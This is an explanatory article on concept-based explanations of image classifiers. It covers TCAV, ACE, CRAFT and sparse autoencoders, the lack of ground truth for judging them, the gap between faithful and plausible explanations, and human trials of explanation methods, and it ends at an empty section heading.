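# Human-interpretable concepts in image classifiers, and how to judge an explanation without ground truth

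## Concepts in image classifiers and the missing ground truth

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns the name of a class, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers through long chains of arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the answers match the labels on a large collection of example pictures. Nobody writes down a rule such as "zebras have stripes". A concept explanation is an attempt to recover statements of that kind after training. It names properties that people can recognise in images, such as stripes, wheels or the colour red, and gives a number for how much the classifier's answer depends on each.

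A classifier's predictions are easy to check against the labels on its test images, but no dataset records which properties the network used to make them. Researchers still disagree about what should count as evidence that an explanation is correct.

### From pixels to scores

A network processes an image in layers. The first layer turns the pixel values into a new list of numbers, and each later layer turns the previous layer's list into another. The list that layer $l$ produces for an image $x$ is that layer's *activation* for the image, written $f_l(x)$. If the list has $m$ entries, the activation is a point in an $m$-dimensional space. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a *logit*, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities.

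We can split the network into two parts at layer $l$. The lower part, $f_l$, maps an image $x$ to its activation at that layer. The upper part, $h_{l,k}$, maps the activation to the logit for class $k$, so the image's zebra logit is $h_{l,\text{zebra}}(f_l(x))$. Most concept methods use the activation at layer $l$ because it is richer than a list of pixels and the network has not yet reduced it to a single prediction.

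Before concepts came into fashion, the usual way to explain a prediction was the *saliency map*, a picture that marks the pixels that supposedly mattered. One common recipe computes, for the pixel at each position $(a,b)$, the derivative

$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}},$$

where $h_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for the whole image. The derivative measures how fast the logit would change if that one pixel changed a little. Software then paints the large values bright.

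A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a classifier, but not what the network detected there. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog beside two maps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other of the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same, since such maps tend to highlight edges whatever the class. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) starts with a picture of an astronaut on the Moon that a widely used network labelled "shovel". A heatmap of the picture doesn't explain the mistake. The CRAFT method explains it with two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants", which are both common in photographs of people shovelling (the pants when people are clearing snow from a driveway). Similarly, *Visual-TCAV* (2024) examines an image of an ox that a network classified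 as a dalmatian, and attributes more than half of the dalmatian logit to the concept "spotted".

Another method produced these satisfying explanations, and a reader who finds the ski pants example persuasive still doesn't know whether the network computed anything like it.

### TCAV, step by step

The best-known concept method is TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They describe an interpretation as a function $g: E_m \to E_h$, where the axes of $E_m$ are pixels and activations and the axes of $E_h$ are the concepts people think in. TCAV assumes that a linear $g$ is good enough for many concepts. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, a survey by Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), describes linear models of this type as the basis of essentially every method that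 checks a trained network for concepts named in advance.

**Collecting images.** The analyst picks a concept $C$, say "striped", and gathers a set $P_C$ of pictures that show it and a set $N$ of random pictures. Together these form the *probe dataset*, the images on which the explanation method runs, which is distinct from the classifier's training data. The concept need not be one of the classifier's classes, and the sets can be small. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The pictures define the concept, sometimes with surprising results. When the team built a "CEO" concept from photographs and sorted striped images by their closeness to it, the top three were pinstripes.

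The analyst runs both sets through the network up to layer $l$ and records the activations there. A linear classifier, which is a second, simple model, then finds the flat boundary that best separates the activations of $P_C$ from those of $N$. This boundary would be a line if each activation had two numbers, but with thousands it is a hyperplane. The *concept activation vector* (CAV), written $v_C^l$, is the vector of length one at right angles to the boundary, pointing toward the side of the concept images. It is the direction in which activations move as images become more striped, or at least more like the striped examples.

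That classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures roughly indicates whether the layer carries the concept. Kim and colleagues found that simple concepts such as colours were separable throughout the network, while objects became easier to separate in the later layers. An analyst who tests only one layer may therefore miss a concept that is clear in another.

**Measuring sensitivity.** Next comes the class under study. For each image $x$ of class $k$, the analyst asks how fast the logit of class $k$ would change if the activation moved a little along the CAV:

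$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l .$$

This is the *concept sensitivity*. Software computes the right-hand form by multiplying the gradient of the logit (the list of its derivatives with respect to each entry of the activation) entry by entry with the CAV and adding up the products. The calculus is the same as for a saliency map, but the result is one number per concept instead of one per pixel.

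**Counting.** The *TCAV score* is the share of the class's images whose concept sensitivity is positive. With $X_k$ for the set of images of class $k$,

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|} .$$

As a toy example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, the CAV for "striped" is $(0.8,\ 0.6)$, which has length one, and the class has five zebra images.

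| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra logit | Product with the CAV | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0.6) | −0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 | −0.50 |
| 5 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.22 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. A step of 0.1 along the CAV would raise the zebra logit by about 0.08 for the first image and lower it by about 0.05 for the fourth. *α-TCAV* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of the score: near 1, the concept mostly pushes towards the class; near 0, it mostly pushes away; and near 0.5, it has no consistent influence. On that interpretation, the toy network relies on stripes to recognise zebras.

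The TCAV score counts the signs of the sensitivities and ignores their sizes, so the fourth image could have a sensitivity of −50 and the score would still be 0.8. The score also depends on the exact direction of the CAV, which varies with the random pictures the analyst draws. A CAV of $(1, 0)$ on the same five gradients gives a score of 0.6. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV against many random sets and test the scores for significance. The sensitivity describes a small hypothetical step away from the image, so a picture with no stripes can have a high sensitivity to "striped". Strictly, a high TCAV score describes slopes in activation space, and "the network relies on stripes" is an interpretation of those slopes.

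On two well-known classifiers, GoogleNet and Inception V3, the method gave some results most people would have guessed, such as red being important for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Less comfortably, it found that the concept "female" mattered for the class "apron", and that "arms" was the most important of the concepts tried for "dumbbell". The dumbbell result fits an earlier observation that a picture made to excite the network's dumbbell response showed an arm holding one.

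### Concepts that nobody named in advance

TCAV tests only the concepts an analyst chooses. If nobody gathers pictures of jerseys, TCAV can't show that jerseys affect the classifier's predictions. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, considered this a serious weakness because choosing the concepts lets human expectations shape the explanation. Their algorithm, ACE, searches for concepts automatically.

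ACE takes about 50 images of one class and divides each into segments at three levels of fineness (about 15, 50 and 80 segments per image) to try to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network, and groups segments with similar activations. It then discards segments that are far from the rest of their group as noise. Each remaining group is a candidate concept, and its segments are the example images for a TCAV score. For police vans, ACE ranked the tyre and the police logo high and the asphalt under the van low. For basketball, it ranked the players' jerseys first, above the ball.

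Clustering forces each segment into exactly one group, and a good part of the image ends up in the bin. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced it with non-negative matrix factorisation in a method they call ICE. The technique rewrites each activation as a sum of a few shared directions, with no negative amounts allowed. An activation of $(4, 2, 3)$, for instance, might come out as $2 \times (2, 1, 0) + 3 \times (0, 0, 1)$: two units of one concept and three of another. In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues use the same idea on random crops of images. They stack the activations of $n$ crops into a matrix $A$ and solve

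$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^{\mathsf T} \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the concept directions, the rows of $U$ record how much of each concept a crop contains, and the double bars stand for the total squared error over all entries. If a concept looks like a muddle, CRAFT takes the tenth of the crops that show it most strongly and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, which may split the muddle into parts.

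CRAFT also works from the images that the network assigned to a class, including those it got wrong. Fel and colleagues explain that they want to understand the model rather than how people labelled the data, and that using only correctly classified images would hide the model's failures.

Factorisation is also approximately invertible, which gave ICE the "invertible" in its title. The pieces add up to something close to the original activation, so an analyst can feed the rebuilt activation into the upper half of the network and count how often the predicted class stays the same. Zhang and colleagues compared several factorisations this way. Principal component analysis, an older technique that permits negative amounts, preserved the predictions best, but people found the non-negative concepts more meaningful. This gap between reproducing the network's behaviour and making sense to people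 is small here, but much larger in later examples.

The newest of these techniques is the *sparse autoencoder*, which researchers first developed for language models and have since carried over to images. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of directions. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, state it in two lines. For an activation $a$,

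$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\mathsf T}(a - b)\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}^{\mathsf T} z + b .$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns the activation into a long code $z$, with $b$ as a fixed offset. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, and the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ rebuilds the activation from the entries that remain. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the number or size of active entries. The long code addresses the problem that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a network hard to interpret one neuron at a time. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that the code is usually between two and over a hundred times as long as the activation, which can mean more than 100,000 entries.

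Nobody can look through that many entries by hand, so the common practice is to collect the images that activate an entry and have a language model propose what they have in common. A person usually names clusters and factorised directions after looking at the crops. In every case the name is a guess, because any set of pictures shares many things. Klotz and colleagues list ways in which sparse autoencoders make the guess harder. One concept can split over several entries, so that "striped belly" becomes an entry for stripes and another for the belly region. A general entry can fail to activate on cases that a specialised one has taken over. Concepts that often occur together can merge into one entry. They see no guarantee that the learned entries match the concepts people find meaningful, unless the design of the autoencoder happens to match the structure of the data.

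All the methods so far analyse an existing network. Another approach builds named concepts into the classifier itself. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts concepts and then uses them to predict the class.

### Why an explanation has no accuracy

Accuracy is the share of answers that match a record of the right answers, which for an image classifier is the set of image labels. Computing the accuracy of an explanation method would require a list of networks and, for each, a trustworthy statement of what it relied on. Concept explanations lack this *ground truth*. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), which compares ways of computing CAVs, notes that the true concept sensitivity of a deep network is commonly unavailable. Several apparent substitutes for ground truth are inadequate.

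Image labels record what is in a picture, so they can't show whether a classifier made a correct prediction for the wrong reason. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin set up a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background. It predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. They then chose ten test pictures to show people, including one wolf without snow and one husky with it. The classifier got those two wrong and the other eight right, so anyone checking it only against the labels would have thought it a passable wolf detector.

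In ImageNet, a standard dataset for training image classifiers, basketballs and jerseys often appear together, though nobody planned it. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of its basketball pictures and found a jersey in 48. A network that detects balls and one that detects jerseys would have almost the same accuracy on such pictures, so we couldn't use accuracy to distinguish them.

Concept labels do not provide the missing ground truth either. If someone labels every image that contains stripes, the labels show where the network could have used stripes, but not whether it did. Even if a direction in the network's activation space correlates with these labels, Klotz and colleagues point out that background cues or other properties that tend to appear with stripes could produce the same correlation.

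A classifier's weights are in one sense a complete record of how it reached its answer, since anyone with the file can repeat the computation exactly. But the weights are numbers, and none is labeled "stripes" or "snow". To check a claim about stripes against the weights, one must first translate them into claims about concepts, and that translation (the function $g$ of Kim and colleagues) is what is being evaluated.

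A fourth candidate is the network's output. One can build a *surrogate*, a simple model meant to reproduce the classifier's outputs from the explanation alone, and score it by how often the two agree. This is a real measure of accuracy, and people do compute it. Rudin objects that two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. In her criminal justice example, a model uses age and criminal record, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both inputs correlate with race in the data she discusses, so a surrogate that uses race could match the model's outputs fairly well, but it would wrongly attribute a black defendant's prediction to his race. Rudin adds that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model itself, so some loss is unavoidable, and a surrogate that agrees 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%.

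One way to judge an explanation without ground truth is to compare it with expert knowledge. Kim and colleagues did this for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the concepts with high TCAV scores were the ones doctors use. For grade 1, however, a type of aneurysm that points to a higher grade also scored fairly high. Doctors' knowledge of the disease could not settle whether the network was using the wrong evidence or the explanation was inaccurate. Kim and colleagues had some evidence that the network was at fault, since it often graded mild cases as moderate, which is the error one would expect if it gave that aneurysm too much weight. If the high-scoring concepts had all matched the doctors' criteria, nobody would have had a reason to investigate, even if the explanation had been wrong.

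### Faithful and plausible

The eye example depends on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew for text-processing software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and that applies equally to images. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. Neither property implies the other. A doctor would find the textbook list of eye symptoms plausible whether or not the network had used it, but the list would be faithful only if the network had.

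Jacovi and Goldberg's clearest example of the gap is an explanation generator, a second program added to a finished classifier. It has learned from explanations written by people to produce a sentence for each decision. For images, it might say of a bird, "this is a cardinal because it has a red crest". The sentence is fluent and true of cardinals, and it resembles what a birdwatcher would say because birdwatchers wrote the training examples. But the classifier may have relied on the snowy branch the bird was sitting on, and nothing in the generator's training rewards it for identifying what the classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when somebody acts on it, such as a judge who takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

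Concept methods run the same risk in a less obvious way. Clustering and factorisation choose directions that reconstruct the activations well, but these directions may not preserve the prediction. Suppose one entry of the activation varies only between 0 and 0.1, but the upper half of the network multiplies it by 100 to get the logit. A factorisation can ignore that entry with almost no increase in reconstruction error and so lose the information that determined the class, even if the remaining concepts look good. Bhusal, Rampazzi and Clifford (2025), in *FACE*, attribute this kind of mismatch to methods that use only activations, and add a term to the factorisation that penalises any difference between the class probabilities before and after it. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, also object that many methods assume a network's concepts belong to one class, cover a small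 patch of the image, or match what people expect.

There is evidence that the problem is common. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) applied one surrogate test to a range of discovery methods and found that many with visually appealing concepts failed to reproduce the predictions of the network they were meant to explain. Faithfulness also seems to vary from concept to concept within the same system. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) found this in explanations of medical images by disturbing the relevant regions and observing the concept response, and concluded that each concept needs its own check.

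Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even careful readers cannot spot unfaithful explanations, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct explanations for a method to learn from. Human judges can rate plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness is loose, since it leaves open what a model's "reasoning process" is and how to compare two of them, and researchers have filled the gap with definitions that do not always agree.

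Researchers hold five views on how to deal with the missing ground truth. Some favour human trials, arguing that explanations are meant for people and should be judged by whether they help people predict the classifier's answers or catch its mistakes. Others would remove or alter a concept, in the image or inside the network, and check whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. A third, more statistical view is that an explanation should not be believed if it changes when the analyst draws a new sample of images or reruns the software with a different random seed. A fourth group would test each explanation method on classifiers deliberately trained to rely on known features. Others, notably Rudin, would stop explaining finished black boxes and instead build classifiers whose predictions have to pass through named concepts, though Jacovi and Goldberg reply that the claim that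 a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs checking.

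## The view that human trials should decide

People ask for an explanation of a classifier to help them with a task. A doctor wants to decide whether to accept a diagnosis, and an engineer wants to find out why the network keeps confusing two birds. Researchers who favour human trials conclude that an explanation is good if people who have seen it do such tasks better than people who haven't. The task must have an answer that the experimenter can check, because otherwise the trial only collects opinions.

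Human trials can test an explanation without ground truth because anyone can run the network and see what it answers. If an explanation has taught people the network's rule, they should be able to predict its answers for pictures they have never seen. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) call a person who makes these predictions a "meta-predictor". An explanation that misdescribes the network teaches people a wrong rule, so they predict badly. They also predict badly from a complete list of the weights, which is accurate but teaches them nothing. Colin and colleagues want one measure that penalises both failures, and they do not propose asking people which explanation they find plausible.

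### Three levels of evaluation

The usual framework for these trials comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). (Kim also led the TCAV work.) They complained that researchers mostly judged interpretability by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. If a system is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers count the errors doctors make when diagnosing patients with and without the explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.

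*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people, but lay participants replace the doctors and do a shorter, simpler task, such as guessing the model's output. This is cheaper and allows more participants. It suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people can follow in a hurry.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no human subjects. The researcher computes a formal property that stands in for quality, such as the number of concepts in the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow such proxies because human experiments take time and money and need ethical approval, but they consider a proxy most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model or property it measures. Nearly all automatic scores for image explanations belong to this level, and whether human experiments have validated them is an empirical question.

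### What the participants do

Human-grounded trials differ a great deal in what they ask of people, and some of them say nothing about the network.

The simplest design asks people to rate an explanation, or to pick the better of two. No answer is right or wrong, so the ratings measure plausibility. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, report that early human studies of visual explanations typically asked participants which explanation seemed more reasonable, or which model they trusted more after seeing the explanations.

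In a second design, common for concept explanations, participants see a set of image crops and either write down what the crops share or match the set to a marked region in a new picture. If they agree, the crops have something visible in common. However, participants may all agree that a set of zebra crops shows stripes even if stripes have no effect on the zebra logit.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the third design *forward simulation*. Participants predict the model's output for an image, and the experimenter marks them against what the model really answered, whether or not that was the correct class. Colin and colleagues score an explanation method by the ratio

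$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training on } K \text{ images with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training on the same images without them})}.$$

They then combine the scores for several values of $K$. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), subtracts the two probabilities instead of dividing them. If explanations raise the probability from 60% to 75%, the ratio is 1.25 and the difference is 15 percentage points.

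The denominator matters because participants can predict many of the classifier's outputs without an explanation. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a person who ignores the explanation and correctly names the animal will predict the output 90% of the time. Explanations can also leak the answer. An explanation that just encoded the predicted class, say with a coloured dot, would let people predict the output perfectly while teaching them nothing about how the classifier works. Colin and colleagues therefore show explanations only during training and hide them during the test.

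Even a participant who clearly succeeds at forward simulation may have learned a different rule from the classifier's that happens to give the same answers. Rudin pointed out the same limit for surrogate models.

The last design asks people to tell the model's right predictions from its wrong ones, and scores their answers against the image labels. This is close to what many users need, but it is a poor test of faithfulness because a faithful explanation need not expose a mistake. If a network takes a husky for a wolf because of its ears, a faithful explanation will point to the ears, and people may judge the prediction right because the ears look like a wolf's.

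### Predicting what excites a unit

Some of the most careful trials concern the parts of a network rather than its final answer. A layer of an image network consists of *units*, and researchers want to know which pattern each unit responds to. *Feature visualisation*, a popular method, adjusts the pixels of an artificial picture step by step until the picture activates a chosen unit very strongly. The resulting pictures are striking, with swirling fur and floating eyes, but people disagreed about whether they were informative.

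Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, turned the disagreement into a task for human participants. Each participant saw reference images for one unit of the Inception V1 network, some that activated it strongly and some that barely activated it, and then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. The reference images were synthetic in one condition and photographs from ImageNet in another, and a third condition had none. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

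The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic references, 92% with photographs, and close to chance without references. When they were right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and had not expected them to work better. The result held in a second experiment with 23 people, where lay participants and people who knew such networks did not differ significantly. With only one reference image, accuracy was still higher with photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (about 65%).

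Using photographs as test images may give reference photographs an unfair advantage, but Borowski and colleagues argue that this is the right test because users want to know how a network behaves on natural images. Supporters of feature visualisation had claimed that it shows more precisely what a unit responds to because it isn't limited to natural images. The trial found no evidence of this.

The result matters for concept explanations because people usually name a sparse autoencoder entry or a factorised direction by looking at the pictures that activate it most. Borowski and colleagues tested this practice on single units. Their 92% result is weaker support than it appears, because they deliberately made the task as easy as possible by drawing the two test photographs from the extremes of the unit's range. They said that harder test images might give different results.

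In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same game on a much larger scale to see whether bigger networks and datasets had made units easier to interpret. They tested 767 units from nine networks, which ranged in size from 6.8 million weights (GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1) to 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks, and about 30 people judged each unit.

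Scale made no practical difference. With photographs, people scored around 80% on all nine networks, and slightly lower on the two newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old by then. With synthetic images, people tended to score worse on more accurate networks.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then made the game slightly harder on two of the networks. They kept the same reference images but took the strongly activating test photograph from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, with a matching change at the other end. Performance dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. They checked whether the less extreme photographs belonged to a separate mode of the unit's behaviour, which would have made the harder game unfair, but the activations tapered off smoothly with no second peak. So a person who looks at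 the pictures that activate a unit most and writes down "stripes" may have described little more than its most extreme responses.

### Trust in wrong answers

Kim, Meister and colleagues developed HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), a framework for studying people who use explanations to decide whether to believe a classifier. They tested four explanation methods in 19 studies of 50 participants each. GradCAM produces heatmaps for an already trained network. BagNet makes its prediction by adding up evidence from small patches of the image, so its heatmaps are part of the computation. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with *prototypes*, small patches from the training pictures. Most of the studies used photographs of birds because few participants could identify the species by themselves.

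In the *agreement* task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the *distinction* task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim, Meister and colleagues hid the class names in both tasks.

| Method, on bird photographs | Believed the prediction when it was right | Believed it when it was wrong | Picked the correct class of four, model right | Picked the correct class of four, model wrong |
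|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions for every method, so the explanations gave them little help in noticing errors. Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations produce trust even in errors. But the studies don't quite establish that the explanations caused the trust, because they compared participants with chance and had no group that saw the same predictions without explanations. People may simply tend to assume that a computer is right.

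For GradCAM and BagNet, participants also had to say which of the four classes the model had chosen. When the model was wrong, people with GradCAM heatmaps identified its choice 53.6% of the time, but found the correct class only 26.4% of the time. A researcher who ran only the first test would call GradCAM moderately informative, and one who ran only the second would call it useless. (The explanations stayed on the screen throughout, so some of that 53.6% may be the leakage that Colin and colleagues guard against.)

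The participants also rated their understanding on a five-point scale, averaging 3.7 after they read about the method and 3.5 after they learned how well they had done. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse. This is a good reason not to rely on people's own reports of whether an explanation helped.

### Whether automatic scores predict usefulness

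Colin and colleagues ran the most direct check of whether automatic scores can stand in for people. They tested six kinds of heatmap with 1,150 participants in three scenarios, measuring whether people could predict the model's output. One scenario was the wolf and husky problem from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's paper, with a network that relied on the background. Ribeiro's team had asked people whether they trusted the model. Another scenario used leaves from two plant families that lay people cannot tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which a standard network often confuses.

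Each participant saw five training images with the network's answers, took a test on seven new images without explanations, and repeated this twice. One group saw no explanations. A control group saw heatmaps computed from the picture alone, not from the network, to check whether any colourful overlay made people pay more attention. For the wolves and the foxes, half of the images were ones the network got wrong, so a participant who just named the animal would do no better than chance.

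| Heatmap method | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (unrelated to the network) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency (plain derivative) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

A utility of 1 means that people did no better with an explanation than without one. GradCAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad gave significant gains on wolves, and Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave significant gains on leaves. No method helped on foxes. The control maps brought no real gain on any of the three, so attention does not explain the improvements.

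Colin and colleagues then compared these utility scores with a standard automatic measure of faithfulness called *deletion*. A program removes the pixels that the heatmap marks as most important and records how far the class score drops. The relationship between deletion scores and utility was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods on wolves and leaves scored among the best on deletion. With only twelve data points, from six methods in two scenarios, this is weak evidence for a negative relationship, but a strong positive one should have been visible. Kim, Meister and colleagues similarly found near-zero correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and three automatic measures of how well a GradCAM heatmap located the object.

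On this view, deletion has failed the validation that Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for. But a heatmap could also be faithful and still useless, and the fox results suggest this. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A heatmap that highlights the ears of both foxes may be accurate without showing whether the network uses their width or their points. Colin and colleagues conclude that users need to know "what" as well as "where".

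That is an argument for concept explanations, which are meant to supply this, but it isn't yet evidence that they work. Colin and colleagues didn't test any concept explanations. They mention another trial, on synthetic images with known biases, in which people shown concept-based explanations did no better than people shown no explanation.

### Concept trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent concept papers include human trials, such as the user study that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran for FaCT. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example. In its method, a language model lists visible attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a second program finds them in photographs. The method then computes a CAV from the matching regions and draws a map of where each concept contributes to the prediction.

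A trial with 58 participants compared ConEx with ACE and MCD, another discovery method. It was modelled on the trial Zhang and colleagues had used for ICE. Participants saw an ImageNet picture with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidate concepts from the same class. They also said which candidates they could recognise and described those in a word or two.

| Method | Chose the matching concept | Found the concept recognisable | Similarity of descriptions of the same concept |
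|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72% | 70% | 0.52 |
| ACE | 58% | 50% | 0.41 |
| MCD | 34% | 62% | 0.47 |

A single random guess would be correct 20% of the time. Participants could choose up to three candidates when they were unsure, so the chance level may be higher, and MCD's 34% may not be far above it. In a separate exercise, people rated the clarity of ConEx's concept sets at 8.3 out of 10 and their fit to the class at 8.5, but they did not rate any rival method.

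ConEx's advantage over ACE is large, and people who read such explanations would rather have concepts they can recognise. But participants matched pictures to pictures without predicting anything about the network, so they would have done equally well if the network had ignored beaks altogether. This kind of test also favours ConEx, because its concepts begin as phrases that a language model wrote, while ACE finds groups of image segments that may not mean anything to a person. Elisha and colleagues see their results as support for the idea that faithfulness can make explanations easier to understand. Their evidence for faithfulness comes from other experiments, which intervene on the image, so the trial adds evidence only about comprehensibility.

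In this respect, the tasks in the older trials were harder. Colin and colleagues asked people to predict the classifier's output, and Borowski and colleagues asked them to predict a unit's response.

### Replacing the participants

Human judgements are slow to collect, so researchers have tried to build programs that reproduce them. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the player in Borowski's game with DreamSim, a model of visual similarity tuned to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike.

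Let $E^+$ be the reference images that excite the unit strongly and $E^-$ those that excite it least. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the two test images, of which $q^+$ is the right choice, and let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between an image and a reference set. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\,\big[\,\big(s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)\big) - \big(s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)\big)\,\big]\Big),$$

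where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how confident the program is. Suppose $q^+$ has similarity 0.70 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has 0.35 and 0.45. The expression in square brackets is $0.40 - (-0.10) = 0.50$, and with an $\alpha$ of 6, $p$ is about 0.95. The average of $p$ over 20 rounds is the unit's *machine interpretability score*.

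Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel first checked the score against the human answers from the 2023 study, after using 5% of those units to set $\alpha$. The correlation was 0.98 for the averages of whole networks and 0.80 for single units. They estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.82 for single units, because with about 30 answers per unit, some of the variation between units is due to chance.

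They also checked the program by making predictions in advance. They used it to pick the easiest and hardest untested units it could find in two networks, then recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the units the program rated easy and worst on those it rated hard, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation on the new data was 0.85.

This let them score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, which broadens the disappointing result from 2023.

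The validation is unusually thorough, but it also raises a doubt about what the original game measures. DreamSim's only information about the unit is the pictures. If it can match people almost as well as the noise allows just by comparing how images look, then people may be doing much the same, and the game may mostly measure whether the pictures that activate a unit most strongly resemble each other. The proposed use of the score, training networks to score highly, also carries a risk. The score was checked only on networks that had not been trained that way, and a network trained for it might raise its score without making the game any easier for people.

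Researchers on language models have gone further and let a second language model read a written explanation and judge how well pieces of text fit it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a procedure in which the judge rates every word or fragment of a document on a scale of up to ten levels. The paper is about structural shortcuts in the data for such tests, which could let an automatic judge give sensible-looking scores without using the explanation. An automatic stand-in for human judges of image explanations would need the same scrutiny.

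### Cost, dependence on the task, and familiarity

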